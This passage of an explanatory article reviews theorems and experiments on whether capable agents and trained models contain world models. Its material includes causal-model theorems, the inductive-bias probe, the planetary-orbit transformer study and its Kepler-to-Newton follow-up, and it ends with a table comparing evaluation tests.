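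If an experimenter makes a road icy with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, and an untouched road is icy with probability q, the total probability of ice is p + (1 − p)q. A perfect dispatcher switches to chains when this total passes one half. If the dispatcher switches at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.2. The experimenter can repeat the test while holding the temperature below freezing, and then above it. If the switching point moves, temperature affects ice. Similar comparisons reveal the other causal links, even between variables the dispatcher never observes.

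The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent, except in rare, finely tuned environments. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the reconstruction may omit weak causal links.

The proof assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the environment. Fitting snow chains doesn't change the weather, but driving changes where the car is, so the theorem doesn't cover navigation. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes such an extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

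### Success at many goals requires a map

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cover agents that move around, but they vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. They assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees the true state. For goals made of up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

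Their proof turns each unknown probability into a bet. Suppose a move from A to B across ice works with probability P. The agent's goal is to try the move ten times, returning to A after each attempt, and to commit at the start to either "at most r successes" or "more than r". It can't influence the ice, so it should choose the more likely outcome. If P is 0.8, more than seven successes has a probability of 68%, and more than eight has a probability of 38%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 7 and "at most r" when r is 8, and an observer can infer from this switch that P is near 0.8.

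With imperfect agents, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.06 when n is 101 and 0.006 when n is 10,001. If a move fails once in a thousand attempts, the limit at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times the failure rate. A capable agent can therefore have almost no information about rare events, such as the closure of a street that is nearly always open.

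Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can extract any transition probabilities from an agent whose goals concern only the next state, even if it achieves them as well as possible. An agent needs a world model only when its goals take several steps.

Tests of the method used agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

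Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions partly at random and don't see the full state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and shows that agents with a limited view need a memory that separates situations with different futures.

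Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Even if the table of 640 answers labels the closures only as 1 to 5, an observer can work out which street each number stands for. The closure under which the table no longer sends a car at B straight to G must be B–G. The table therefore contains the map in the sense of these theorems, but it has no internal model in the sense of Li and colleagues.

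### Why coping with some changes is not enough

The first section's policy for trips to G never uses the street A–C. Its four rules handle every forced detour and any new color of street sign, but they would be just as correct in a town without A–C. So an observer can't tell from the policy whether A–C exists, but the agent needs that street once B–G closes.

The theorems avoid this problem by requiring success across a wide enough range of shifts or goals. Richens and Everitt require robustness to shifts in every relevant variable. They expect, but do not prove, that agents robust to fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal structure. Nayebi points out that, in general, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

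Success at new goals doesn't guarantee success in a changed environment. If a barrier and a warning light always appear together, a planner can reach every goal without representing whether the barrier switches on the light or the light lowers the barrier. If someone disconnects the light, however, the planner needs that information. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

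All these results infer a model from an agent's success, so they don't prove that an agent that fails has no model. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent may have learned one but plan badly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to work out good decisions after a known shift. If an agent knows what has changed and still decides badly, it either lacks a correct model or fails to use it well, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

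### Testing what a model learns next

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* introduced another approach, the inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model generalizes when it learns something new. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. If a model has learned the states of a world, it should easily learn patterns that depend on those states.

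With a small set of states, such as five positions on a line, the probe works as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 move sequences, each labeled according to the state it leads to.
3. Record the model's predictions for new sequences.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

Sequences that lead to the same state should always get the same prediction, while predictions for sequences that lead to different states should match only by chance. The probe scores each property separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the model is uninformative.

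On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states, although its top predictions were always legal moves. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

Part of the problem was that the models tended to group states by their legal next moves. The transformer's separation score on Othello was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five types of network showed this gap in both tasks.

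The probe's practical value is less clear. Models with better probe scores tended to be less accurate on three new Othello tasks, such as judging which color has more pieces, although the study reports that they learned these tasks better. It gives the correlations without their signs, and recalculating them from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme score strongly affects these figures, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks. Pretraining itself clearly helped. The pretrained transformer judged the majority color correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same network trained from scratch. The pretrained transformer had therefore learned something reusable about the board despite its mediocre probe scores.

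### Orbits without gravity

The study's best-known experiment used planets. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

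The force predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the program was given predictions from a simple learner that had received the true positions, velocities and masses, it found the correct law every time.

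That comparison favors the simple learner, because a small planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from the positions it saw. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the transformer two true force values from each test system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. It also did poorly on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect the visible motion. The missing masses therefore probably don't explain the whole failure.

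### Which built-in biases lead to Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the transformer received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring bins are no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a scattered cloud of points. This map didn't give the model the accurate distances it would need to calculate gravity.

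They made three changes, using simpler data with one planet per system and a sun of fixed strength:

- They used continuous coordinates, so that nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
- They added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to tolerate its own small errors. Without noise, predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They limited the model to the last two positions.

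The last change determined what the model learned. With 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

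The physics helps explain this. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model that sees only two positions already has the first two terms, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model with a longer history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. The Keplerian model also made better long-range predictions, because a long history averages out noise. Low prediction error is therefore a poor guide to which laws a model has learned, much as it was to whether the image-based planners would succeed.

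The same equation makes the probe result somewhat less impressive. The force's horizontal and vertical components are each roughly a fixed combination of the model's two inputs and its output, which is close to the trivial cases that Li and colleagues want to exclude. But the probes also recovered the force's magnitude, which is not such a simple combination.

Liu and colleagues make a good case that the original failure came from particular design choices rather than a general limit of transformers. But their evidence comes from linear probes, while the original test measured a model's behavior after fine-tuning, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

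They also speculate that a Newtonian model would cope better with situations far from its training data, but their own setup suggests a counterexample. Two positions are enough to determine a planet's location and velocity, but not how strongly the sun pulls. If the sun's mass doubled, the two-position model would keep applying the old force. A model can therefore have the right kind of law and still fail after a small change because one of its constants is out of date.

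### What each test can establish

The tests are most useful together. With the taxi models, forced detours exposed the failures, and editing the activations helped locate their cause.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-move accuracy | The model rarely chooses an illegal next move in the tested situations | That it tracks its position or has a map, since many places allow the same moves |
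| Probe | Information about the state is present in the activations; an untrained network as a control helps show that training put it there | That the model uses the information, or that information a simple probe misses is absent |
| Causal edit | The edited features affect the output in the tested scenes | That the whole map is correct, or that the features stay reliable on longer and harder trips |
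| Forced detour | Whether the planner recovers from unexpected positions; an outdated map cannot explain a failure | Whether a failure comes from missing streets, a lost position or poor planning; success may reflect training on similar detours |
| Structural change | Whether the whole system detects a change, or accepts news of it, and plans around it | That the original map was wrong, since the cause may be missing information, old stored values or a weak search |
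| Transfer to a new task | Whether earlier training helps the model learn something else about the same world | Which representation helped, or that a model that transfers badly has no representation of the state |
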